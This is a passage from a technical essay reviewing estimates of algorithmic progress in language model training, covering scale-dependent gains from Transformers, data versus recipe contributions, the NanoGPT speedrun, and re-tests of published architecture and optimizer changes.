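The rising numbers need not mean that progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues (2024) measured only gains from pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. The later studies also capture some of the gains from post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

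### Ho's review and its weaknesses

In the February 2026 review, Ho's best guess is that algorithms improve 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×. He lists many reasons for doubt. An estimate requires a model's training compute, its release date and a lasting measure of its capability, but companies often keep the compute secret, and tests become too easy for new models within a year or two. There is hardly any public data on post-training compute. Developers also tune models to do well on popular tests, so those scores overstate progress on other tasks. Ho calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" to his own earlier work.

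Ho also checks whether efficiency gains of 10× a year are plausible. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although their designs are not very different. He suspects that much of the gain came from better data and from a few changes whose benefits grow with scale.

However, he points out that different methods all find gains of several times a year. In one direct comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies progress of 2× to 5× a year. Byrnes's essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, finds similar agreement between the 2024 halving time of eight months, Amodei's guess of 4× a year, and a study of falling prices that implies 3× a year.

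The agreement among these figures is weaker evidence than it looks. Several of the studies share authors and rely on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, so an error there would affect all of those studies. The price study measures the cost of running models, not training them. Amodei offered a guess without the data behind it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives only a range, 2× to 6× a year, from a 2024 study. The evidence reasonably supports a severalfold improvement each year, but not a more precise number.

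The uncertainty matters for Karpathy's claim that the parts of the stack contribute equally. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 1.49× a year since 2023. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contribute almost three times as much as chips if they improve by 3× a year, and nearly six times as much if they improve by 10×. If Whitfill's correction to 1.12× is taken literally, chips contribute more than three times as much as algorithms. But the 3× covers architecture, training recipe and data together. If these three contributed equally, each would account for about 1.44× a year, almost the same as chips. The estimates cover only the combined rate, so they cannot show whether the shares are equal.

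### What the datasets leave out

All these datasets consist of models that someone finished and reported, so the rates of progress they measure leave out abandoned and unreported work. Hernandez and Brown based their trend only on networks that set a new efficiency record. Erdil and Besiroglu took at most three of the top models from each paper and excluded those that came from automated searches through many designs. When a paper described ten or more language models, Ho and colleagues preferred those with the lowest loss and excluded minor variations and ablations.

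These choices are sensible for measuring speed, since the question is how little compute the best available methods need. As a check, Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis with every model from each paper and got much the same result, but even that version included only what researchers chose to publish. In the earlier example, laboratory A got five gains from 100 ideas and laboratory B got the same five from ten. The two would add identical points to the dataset. The compute that A used on its 95 failures would not appear, because each point records only the compute of the model's own training run.

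Selection could also distort the measured rate of progress if it became stricter over time. If researchers published the best of ten attempts in 2014 and the best of a thousand in 2023, part of the apparent progress would come from trying more variations and keeping the luckiest. If they published the best of ten in both years, the published models would be better than typical ones by a similar margin each year, and the trend would stay correct. No estimate in the table corrects for changes in selection.

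Research effort certainly grew. Hernandez and Brown noted that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and thought this increase had probably been important for keeping up the pace. They compared this with computer chips, where the density of components kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The compute needed for training could likewise keep halving at a steady rate while the success rate of research falls.

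## Which parts of the stack produced the gains?

The estimates in the previous section combine everything that lowers the compute needed for training. Dividing the gain among its sources requires ablations. Hans Gundlach and six colleagues ran them for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to explain the 22,000× efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

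### Small gains from single changes

Gundlach and colleagues took a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and swapped its components, one at a time, for older ones. They compared how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss all of them could reach. A model with that loss typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 0.5%, so these were very weak models.

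| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each calculation | Normalization after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer | Simple gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalization | 1.09× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05× |

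Normalization rescales the values passing through a network to keep them in a manageable range, and RMSNorm is a simpler way to do this. None of the changes produced a gain as large as 2×.

The combined gains were also smaller than you would expect from multiplying the separate ones. The researchers built a "Retro" Transformer by reverting the activation function, normalization, word-order encoding and learning-rate schedule all at once. The modern version was predicted to be 3.55× as efficient, but the measured gain was 1.33×. When they started from an LSTM instead, the predicted gain was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×.

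They explain the shortfall by comparing the test to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The old engine would run worse there than in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Redundant components would produce the opposite pattern. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, however, because the 1.33× comes from smooth curves fitted to runs of many sizes, while individual training runs give 2.7×.

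Gundlach and colleagues multiplied their measured 7.9× by estimates from other research for changes they had not tested: about 2× for mixture-of-experts, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better tokenization. The result was about 76×, roughly 1/290 of the gain they were trying to explain.

### Gains that grow with scale

The missing factor could come from improvements that help large models more than small ones. To look for them, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best results for each design:

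L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. Even a perfect model would have a loss of 1.9, because text is not fully predictable. A sets the height of the curve, and α sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. They found α = 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

If two designs have the same exponent, one of them needs the same multiple of the other's compute at every scale. The two Transformers come close to this, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the changes in the table as independent of scale. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower. To match the loss of a Retro Transformer that used compute C_T, an LSTM needs compute C_L such that

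A_L · C_L^(−0.067) = A_T · C_T^(−0.089)

Solving for C_L shows that it grows in proportion to C_T^(0.089/0.067), or C_T^1.33. The Transformer's compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two:

C_L / C_T ∝ C_T^0.33

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore roughly doubles the gain. At 10¹⁵ FLOPs, the Retro Transformer was about 5.9× as efficient as the LSTM (7.9 divided by 1.33). The researchers took 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs as the budget of a leading model in 2023, which is 7.1 powers of ten higher. Over that range, the gain grows by a factor of 10^(0.33 × 7.1) ≈ 220, to about 1,300×. The gain rises whenever developers train a larger Transformer, even if no one invents anything new.

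Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They tested several well-known changes on a small model and separated those that depend on compute from those that do not. The compute-dependent changes, all of which alter how the Transformer relates tokens to one another, either did not help the small model or made it slightly worse. A researcher who tries ideas only on small models could discard such changes.

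### The wrong split between parameters and text

To get the full 1,300× gain, developers had to learn how to divide compute between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra compute should go toward adding parameters. The 2022 Chinchilla study found that training text should grow slightly faster than parameters.

| Rule | Parameters grow as | Tokens grow as | Parameters at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs | Tokens at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs |
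|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | C^0.73 | C^0.27 | 50 billion | 43 billion |
| Chinchilla | C^0.45 | C^0.55 | 6 billion | 370 billion |

The last two columns follow from the formulas in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. By the same formulas, a model that follows Kaplan's rule needs about 1.2× as much compute as one that follows Chinchilla's at 10²⁰ FLOPs, 3.7× as much at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18× as much at 10²⁴. Gundlach and colleagues calculated these multiples from the published loss formula and did not train new models to check them.

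They could then reconstruct the whole gain at the scale of 2023:

| Source | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers under Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| All scale-independent changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The remaining 2.6× is roughly the product of 1.33× from the Retro Transformer's components and 2× from mixture-of-experts. The total is equivalent to 2.1× a year, but it is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000×. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenization, many small untested innovations or an error in the exponents could explain the difference.

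Most of the uncertainty in the total comes from the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues widened and narrowed the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25%, keeping the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The first version of the paper gave 6,930×, about twice the current figure. In both versions, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain, so the evidence that the gain is concentrated in those changes is stronger than the evidence for its total size.

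In his review for Epoch AI, Ho accepts that scale dependence explains part of the fast progress he and others had measured, but describes the method as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The LSTM runs stopped short of 10¹⁷ FLOPs. Researchers also spent years learning how to train large Transformers and had little reason to do the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better settings might make LSTMs scale better. They note that simple gradient descent looked hopeless for Transformers until other researchers found that it works fairly well with small batches and high momentum.

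Older evidence on the exponents is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite Droppo and Elibol (2021), who found that Transformer speech models scale better than LSTM ones, and Bansal and colleagues (2022), who found little difference between several translation models, one of which combined the two designs.

### One series of models, two growth rates

Because the gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which old method researchers choose for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that share one design, each using more compute than the last.

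Measured against LSTMs, these models become about 63% more efficient each year. A modern Transformer's gain over an LSTM rises in proportion to C^0.39, so compute growth of 3.5× a year is enough to produce this rate (3.5^0.39 ≈ 1.63). Measured against an ordinary Transformer without mixture-of-experts layers, the same models are always 2× as efficient, so the growth is zero. Both measurements are correct. The 63% rate is the relevant one for estimating how much less compute a 2025 model needs than an LSTM of equal quality, and the zero rate is relevant to whether laboratories are still finding better methods.

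Byrnes imagines a similar case in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and afterwards change only the amount of compute, yet an analyst who compares their models with LSTMs reports fast algorithmic progress every year. Byrnes thinks the estimate by Ho and colleagues is mostly an artefact of this kind. A commenter on the essay doubted this because the dataset includes models from different years that used similar compute. If the later models were no better, the statistical fit should show no progress. But the commenter added that date and compute rise together so closely in the data that the fit cannot separate their effects well. In his review, Ho largely agrees with Byrnes because statistical models like his own assume that gains are the same at every scale.

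### Data against model recipes

The experiments with LSTMs and Transformers used only one dataset, so they could not show what better text contributes. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better text contributes more than all the algorithms. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, which performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 despite having almost the same architecture and training setup. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of artificial text about mathematics, programming and general knowledge, which its developers designed to resemble the tasks they cared about. Millidge also cites the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI, which each earned roughly $1 billion a year, mostly from large AI laboratories.

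Millidge called the argument "theoretically just vibes" and proposed testing it by training a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe separately on 2022 data and 2025 data, with the same compute each time. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy's interviewer, and J. Han published a larger version of this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They used one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections run from OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training text, to UltraFineWeb, which developers filtered with a program that predicts which pages will improve a model.

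Patel and Han trained models with between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOPs, looking for the best split between parameters and text at each budget. They could not compare losses because the models had learned from different text, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the newer text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0× over the six years (1.51× per year), and the newer recipes gave 3.7× (1.24× per year). On a logarithmic scale, text contributed about 1.9 times as much as recipes.

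Patel and Han describe the gains from newer recipes and newer text as mostly independent. In a grid of all 49 combinations of recipe and text, the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in test scores. Their yearly figures suggest more overlap. Independent gains would multiply to about 44×, but moving from the 2019 recipe and text to the 2025 versions gave only 1.57× a year, or about 15× in total. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the newer recipe adds only about 1.25× once the newer text is in place.

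The choice of tests probably inflated the gains credited to data. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suspect this is because the tests mostly reward familiarity with ordinary English web pages. If so, some of UltraFineWeb's advantage may also come from its resemblance to the tests. The recipe figure is uncertain too, because Patel and Han tuned little besides the learning rate. They also used the same tokenizer and text length for every model, so their results leave out any gains from improving either one.

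A larger model might benefit less from careful filtering. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can absorb almost anything useful. J. Tillman's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Forethought, 2026) cites a supporting paper that reports that filtering helps at small scale, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Some evidence from larger runs points the other way. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of runs using 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOPs, in which the researchers claim a 10× gain for their own new dataset, although most older web datasets were within 3× of one another.

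### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, provides a finer record of small improvements. Contestants train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 on eight Nvidia chips and try to reach a fixed loss as quickly as possible. The training text and approximate model size stay the same, so a faster time has to come from a better recipe or better software. METR (2026), a research organisation that studies the abilities of AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31× speedup.

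In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach used the speedrun to estimate the rate of progress. The competition's starting point imitates GPT-2's design, so he spread the gain over the seven years since 2019 and got 1.61× a year at fixed data and size. Spreading it over the competition's 22 months would give about 6.5× a year but would count old discoveries as new. METR classified the records by the origin of their ideas. Ideas that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries produced a 6.7× speedup, adaptations of existing ideas produced 3.0×, and ideas original to the speedrun produced 1.6×.

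Gundlach asked the AI model Claude to sort the records by type and found that architecture contributed most, although many records combined several changes. The early records show how the gains were divided. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether AI can reproduce the speedrun's improvements, includes a list of the first ten records with times and categories. Multiplying the speedups within each category gives the following split for the fall from 45 to 7.8 minutes:

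| Category | Speedup | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 2.1× | 44% |
| Word-order encoding and learning rate | 1.4× | 21% |
| Optimizer | 1.4× | 20% |
| Spreading work over the chips | 1.2× | 8% |
| Newer version of the software framework | 1.1× | 5% |
| Numbers with fewer bits | 1.05× | 3% |

These gains are spread more evenly than those Gundlach and colleagues found between LSTMs and Transformers, since five of the six categories lie within a factor of 1.4 of one another. Architecture still contributed more than twice as much as any other category. The contest starts with a Transformer, so it excludes the largest architectural change, and its models are too small to have shown the full size of that change.

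METR also judged how original each idea was. About 21× of the 31× came from shallow changes, such as tuning a setting or adopting a new library, and moderate ones that required some expertise. Deeper ideas appeared throughout the competition. The best known is Muon, an optimizer introduced in the third record and later used for much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. The classification is subjective, and METR warns that the record leaves out failed ideas.

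From 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover, the ablations imply a gain of 2.85× and the speedrun implies 6.77×. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun tricks work only at small scale or only in this contest, and that the ablations missed some real innovations. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to work on larger models.

Gundlach is also more sceptical about data than Millidge. GPT-2 probably read the same small collection of text about ten times, whereas modern models generally read a much larger collection once. Some of the apparent gain from better text may therefore come from a better choice of how much text to use. He estimates that improving quality at a fixed amount of text gave 2× to 4×, and that quality and quantity together gave about 10× at some scales. Including this 10× raises the yearly gain from about 1.6× to about 2.2×.

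### What the FLOP count misses

Byrnes counts more kinds of progress than the experiments cover. Besides the core learning method, he includes changes that let a model work with long texts, such as ways of computing attention (the Transformer's central calculation) that need less memory. He considers these changes very important but does not know how to quantify them. He separately counts software optimization, better data, and changes that mainly add abilities rather than save compute, such as training models to reason step by step or to handle images.

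Byrnes suspects from this ledger that Amodei counts some gains twice. He takes Amodei's estimate of 4× a year to imply at least 3,000× over seven years and cannot find that much in any of the entries, although he allows that data and long-text methods might account for more than he thinks. The double counting could also involve new hardware. Suppose a company buys chips that can calculate with fewer bits per number and adapts its training software to use them. If costs fall by 1.3×, the company might count this as an algorithmic gain, while an outsider counts the same 1.3× as better hardware.

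A commenter on the essay, writing with heavy help from an AI model, collected figures that support Byrnes on software. In 2019, the Megatron-LM software used 30% of a single chip's theoretical capacity, while large training runs from 2022 to 2025 used 38% to 55%. These figures suggest that better software has less than doubled each chip's efficiency. But the number of chips in a run grew to as many as 32,000, and keeping them busy took a lot of engineering. Gundlach similarly found that gains other than saved FLOPs contributed a factor of only about 1.1× to the speedrun's improvement, partly because the starting code was already well optimized. He estimates that software made training a little more than 2× as efficient over the five years before the contest, with a wide margin of error.

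Systems software and some architectural changes contributed more than these small numbers show. Patel and Han argue that recent work on models was valuable mainly because it made large amounts of compute usable. As models grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory, or slow down because of communication between chips. A change that prevents one of these problems might make no difference in a small run, where the problem doesn't occur. An experiment with 10¹⁹ FLOPs would then measure a gain of 1×, even if no one could train a leading model without the change.

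The experiments also leave out many newer methods. The same commenter listed more than a dozen components of DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, and estimated that Muon alone is worth about 2×. One of Gundlach's co-authors replied that the study covers only the period up to mid-2023 and that Muon, later long-text methods and reinforcement learning were outside its scope. The study does include mixture-of-experts, so that reply does not apply to it. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2× gain from the method, but Tillman cites two studies in which the gain grows with scale, with estimates of 7× at 10²² FLOPs and 20× at 10²⁰. Replacing 2× with 7× would raise the reconstructed total from 3,360× to nearly 12,000× and close about two thirds of the remaining gap on a logarithmic scale. It would also make the gains even more dependent on scale.

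The largest omission from these experiments is training after pre-training. Patel and Han think much of the last two years' progress came from reinforcement learning, which none of the experiments measured. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was equivalent to 10× more pre-training compute, though such models also cost more to run. Tillman expects reinforcement learning to depend on scale, because a model has to succeed sometimes before it can be rewarded, but considers the evidence inconclusive.

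### Which version of the claim survives

Karpathy's claim that the contributions are "surprisingly equal" fails for algorithms at the scale of leading models, where one change of architecture outweighs everything else the researchers tested, if the extrapolation is even roughly right. The claim does better when whole layers are compared at small scale. In Patel and Han's runs, better text gave 1.51× a year, close to the recent 1.49× a year from cheaper chips. Recipes gave 1.24×, about half as much on a logarithmic scale. These figures cover different years, and the overlap between text and recipes makes the shares uncertain, but no layer is negligible.

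The evidence is strongest for Karpathy's point that the parts have to improve together. The Transformer's advantage grew to a factor of hundreds because developers had larger budgets and better chips, and because systems software let them use thousands of chips at once. Better architecture made the extra compute worth buying. The gains therefore depend on one another, which weakens the argument that progress on many fronts would continue if one of them stalled. Using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' numbers, Tillman calculated that efficiency doubled about every 7 months while compute grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Most of the slower gain still came from the move to Transformers. Tillman warns against projecting the slower rate forward, since larger training runs may reveal improvements that nobody can detect today.

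## Do published improvements hold up when others test them?

Gundlach and colleagues measured changes that had already become standard, but researchers publish many more. When others have re-tested published changes under equal conditions, most have given smaller gains than their inventors reported, and many have given none. A minority held up and became widely used. The re-tests mostly use small models and one fixed recipe, so a change that fails a re-test may still be useful.

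### How a gain can appear without an improvement

Two training runs of the same recipe produce slightly different models, because the initial weights and the order of the training text are random. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter language model three times. The three resulting models averaged 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53% on 12 standard tests, a standard deviation of about 0.21 percentage points.

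Suppose a team trains 20 variants of such a model once each, and none is really better or worse than the baseline. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of n variants will on average lead the mean by this many standard deviations:

∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of the curve that lies below x. With 20 variants, luck alone gives the best one an expected lead over the average of 1.87 standard deviations, or about 0.39 percentage points. The lead is 1.16 standard deviations for five variants and 2.51 for a hundred. If the team also runs the baseline once, all 21 runs are equally likely to come first, so some variant beats the baseline 20 times out of 21. If the team trained that variant again, its expected lead would be zero. The same applies if 20 teams try one variant each and only the one with the best result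 publishes.

Unequal tuning can produce a larger false improvement, which persists across repeated runs. Every method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate, and inventors tend to adjust their own method more carefully than the baseline. Several papers that claimed to make training twice as fast had compared their new optimizer with AdamW under OpenAI's recipe for GPT-3. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) made AdamW itself up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters by changing only the learning rate in that recipe.

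Giving both methods the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair, because their best settings differ. The optimizer AdamW works best when its weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, is about 0.1. Lion, which needs less memory, works best at about 0.6.

A baseline can be weak even if the inventors tuned it. Sophia's developers claimed that their optimizer was 2× faster than AdamW, and they did tune AdamW's learning rate for the comparison. But their software did not fully shuffle the training text, which greatly lowered AdamW's best learning rate. With proper shuffling, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia in models with fewer than 500 million parameters.

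Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, estimated how much a limited search for settings worsens an optimizer's results. They tried 23 settings each for AdamW and Muon on two small language models and two small image models, then calculated how well a researcher who tried fewer would have done, measured by average loss over the whole run. With a single setting drawn at random, AdamW was on average 7.5% worse than at its best, and Muon 13.7% worse. With ten settings, both were within 0.7% of their best. Muon's real advantage on the language models, given equal amounts of text, was 3.3% and 4.5%, so poor tuning of either optimizer could have decided the comparison.

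The timing of a comparison matters too. Training recipes lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and Wen and colleagues saw the loss curves of different optimizers cross during this phase, sometimes more than once. A team that compares two methods halfway through a run may therefore pick the one that would have done worse by the end.

### Early re-tests

Researchers ran several checks of whole subfields around 2020, four of which are described in an article on the Society of Petroleum Engineers' website. Davis Blalock and colleagues at MIT examined 81 algorithms for pruning, which removes unneeded connections from a network to make it more efficient. The inventors of all 81 claimed superiority in slightly different ways but had rarely compared their algorithms properly. "Fifty papers in," Blalock recalled, it was not obvious what the state of the art was. When the team compared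 the algorithms side by side, they found no clear evidence of improvement over ten years. This does not prove that nothing improved. Blalock's adviser, John Guttag, suggested that the uneven comparisons might explain the stagnation, since it is hard to improve something that nobody can measure.

Kevin Musgrave of Cornell University studied metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together so that a computer can search for them. He compared a dozen loss functions under the same conditions and found that accuracy had not improved since 2006, contrary to their developers' claims. In 2019, Dacrema and colleagues reproduced seven neural networks that recommend films or products. Six failed to beat much simpler methods from years earlier once the researchers had tuned those methods. Another 2019 analysis, of search engine algorithms, put the field's high point in 2009.

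In language modelling, Melis and colleagues showed in 2017 that a tuned single-layer LSTM was competitive at around 10 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues followed that work to build a strong LSTM baseline for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They confirmed that one layer did better than two at both the smallest and the largest sizes they tried. They also turned off dropout, because a model trained on large amounts of web text hardly overfits, and this clearly lowered the LSTM's loss. A poorly tuned LSTM would have made the Transformer look even better, for reasons unrelated to the Transformer's design.

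### Changes to the Transformer

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, investigated why so few of the proposed changes to the Transformer had caught on. They implemented more than 40 of them in one codebase and compared each with a Transformer of 223 million parameters, keeping either the parameter count or the number of operations about the same. They trained every variant on the same web text with the same settings, then tested it on language understanding, summarization and question answering. They also trained each variant separately to translate English into German.

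Of the 51 variants in the re-test, 15 finished pre-training with a lower loss than the baseline, some by tiny margins. Most of the clear improvements came from simple changes, such as a different activation function or RMSNorm, or from changes that added parameters or slowed the model. The other useful changes came largely from people who had worked in the same codebase. Noam Shazeer, for example, co-authored the re-test and had also proposed SwiGLU and GeGLU, the activation functions that did best, so their success in this study was not fully independent evidence.

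Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques to check whether coding mistakes had caused the failures. Six replied, and all confirmed that the code was correct. The fixed settings might also have held some changes back, so the researchers tried 25 configurations of one failed design, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two did better than the first attempt. The loss after an eighth of the training fell from 2.40 to 2.265, but the ordinary Transformer had reached 2.182. The researchers concluded that changes to the Transformer often do not carry over from one codebase or task to another, and they argued that a truly useful change should not need special settings. That standard favours the baseline, though, because the shared settings came from T5, an earlier Google model almost identical to the baseline.

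Zhao and colleagues at Tencent repeated the exercise with changes proposed since then. They tested 19 of them in models with 1.2 billion parameters, training each on 23 billion tokens of text with identical settings. Seven changes were indistinguishable from the baseline. Six looked better and six worse by more than two standard deviations.

Some of those differences could be luck. If each of 19 useless changes has a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one does is

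1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 62%

To allow for this, Zhao and colleagues divided the 5% threshold by 19, which requires a difference of about three standard deviations. Only Softpick and HybridNorm passed. Softpick sets the Transformer's below-average attention weights to zero, and HybridNorm applies normalization before one part of each layer and after another. HybridNorm failed in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. Normalizing after a calculation is known to let values grow as a network gets deeper, and the larger model had 28 layers instead of 24.

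| Change | Difference at 1.2 billion parameters | Difference at 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| QK-Norm with GeGLU | +0.34 | +1.69 |
| QK-Norm | +0.53 | +1.39 |
| Softpick | +0.93 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | +0.67 | failed to train |
| Attention residuals | −6.11 | −6.67 |
| Sigmoid attention | −16.12 | −18.03 |

The table gives differences from the baseline's average test score in percentage points. QK-Norm rescales the vectors that attention compares. Softpick also scored above the baseline's best run in all three of its runs at the smaller size. If the two methods were equally good, a statistical test on those runs puts the probability of a gap this large at 0.5%, or about 10% after correcting for 19 comparisons, so even this result could still be due to chance.

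The results at 3 billion parameters are more favourable to the changes than the paper's title suggests. Zhao and colleagues successfully trained models with each of seven promising changes at that size, and all seven beat the baseline by at least 0.9 points. If the changes' earlier leads had been pure luck, about half should have fallen behind. However, the researchers trained the larger baseline only once, and an unlucky run would have made all seven look better than they were.

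The re-test also shows that measuring only the loss can miss a failure. Sigmoid attention scores each earlier token independently, whereas the usual method divides a fixed amount of attention among them. The loss with sigmoid attention was only 2.4% above the baseline's, but the test score fell by 16 points.

### Optimizers

Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig compared the then-popular optimizers in *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020). According to a summary by Wen and colleagues, the best optimizer depended on the task, and unequal tuning could explain most of the speedups that inventors had claimed.

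AlgoPerf, a competition organised through the engineering consortium MLCommons, is designed to remove that advantage. Contestants supply only the training algorithm. The organisers run it with fixed chips, models and data, and time how long it takes to reach a target score on tasks such as translation, speech recognition and the reconstruction of medical scans. Under one set of rules, each entry gets five trials per task, with settings drawn from a range the contestant fixed in advance. A second set of rules allows no outside tuning.

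*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results, from about 4,000 training runs. With tuning, five entries beat the baseline, a well-tuned relative of AdamW called NAdamW. The winner, Distributed Shampoo, was about 28% faster. It takes account of how the weights in a layer relate to one another, while AdamW adjusts each weight separately. Without tuning, only Schedule-Free AdamW beat the baseline, and it was about 8% faster. It averages the weights during training, which removes the need to plan how the learning rate should fall. No entry reached the target on every task.

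*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, which compared 13 entries on nine tasks without outside tuning. Schedule-Free AdamW won again. AdEMAMix, an optimizer that adds a long memory of past gradients to AdamW's short one, came second. But it introduced the long memory gradually over 500,000 steps, and none of the tasks lasted much more than 113,000. The long memory therefore hardly took effect, and the entry was in practice an AdamW that ranked high because it was carefully tuned. A version that really used the long memory came 12th.

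Two large re-tests from September 2025 concentrated on language models and came to different conclusions. Wen and colleagues compared 11 optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For each optimizer they adjusted one setting at a time until nothing improved, then used the results at smaller sizes to predict the best settings for the largest model. To measure a speedup, they fitted a curve to AdamW's results,

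L(D) = α · D^(−B) + β

where L is the loss, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. The curve shows how much text AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss. The ratio of the two amounts is the speedup.

No optimizer tested was more than 1.4× as fast as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and SOAP, treat the weights of a layer as a matrix, as Shampoo does. Their speed advantage shrank to about 1.1× in models with 1.2 billion parameters, and at that size it no longer improved test results. With the most training text, AdamW averaged 67.15% on ten tests and Muon averaged 66.98%.

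In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models, using about 30,000 hours of GPU time. AdEMAMix and MARS, another modification of AdamW, clearly performed best, ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to batch size, the amount of text that a model reads between updates. Small batches produce noisy gradients, and AdEMAMix and MARS reduce this noise by averaging over many steps. Semenov and colleagues used about 16,000 or 131,000 tokens per batch in most of their carefully tuned runs, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Wen and colleagues also searched a wider range of learning rates and tuned Muon's more thoroughly.

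Pagliardini co-invented AdEMAMix, so an independent check is useful, and AlgoPerf provides a partial one. The genuine AdEMAMix did badly overall in 2026, but on the language-model task it reached the target in 27% of the permitted time, while the baseline took 38%. Its advantage on language models therefore looks real, but it did not carry over to other tasks with the same settings.

Semenov and colleagues also found that common software defaults can determine which optimizer wins a comparison. Popular training programs stop lowering the learning rate at a tenth of its peak, use very little weight decay and add an extra term to the loss. SOAP beat AdamW under such settings, but AdamW won when the final learning rate was lower, weight decay was higher and the extra term was removed.

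### Improvements that held up

The most widely used components of today's language models have done well in several tests. Narang and colleagues found that SwiGLU reduced the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789 without slowing training, and that RMSNorm alone reduced it to 1.821 and made training slightly faster. They did not test rotary word-order encoding, but it gave a small gain in ablations by Gundlach and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues call the combination of rotary encoding, SwiGLU and RMSNorm the community standard and list Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral among the model families that use it.

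Some choices in the standard recipe don't reflect a measurable advantage. GeGLU and SwiGLU performed almost equally well in 2021, and Zhao and colleagues could not distinguish their performance five years later, but developers still settled on one of them.

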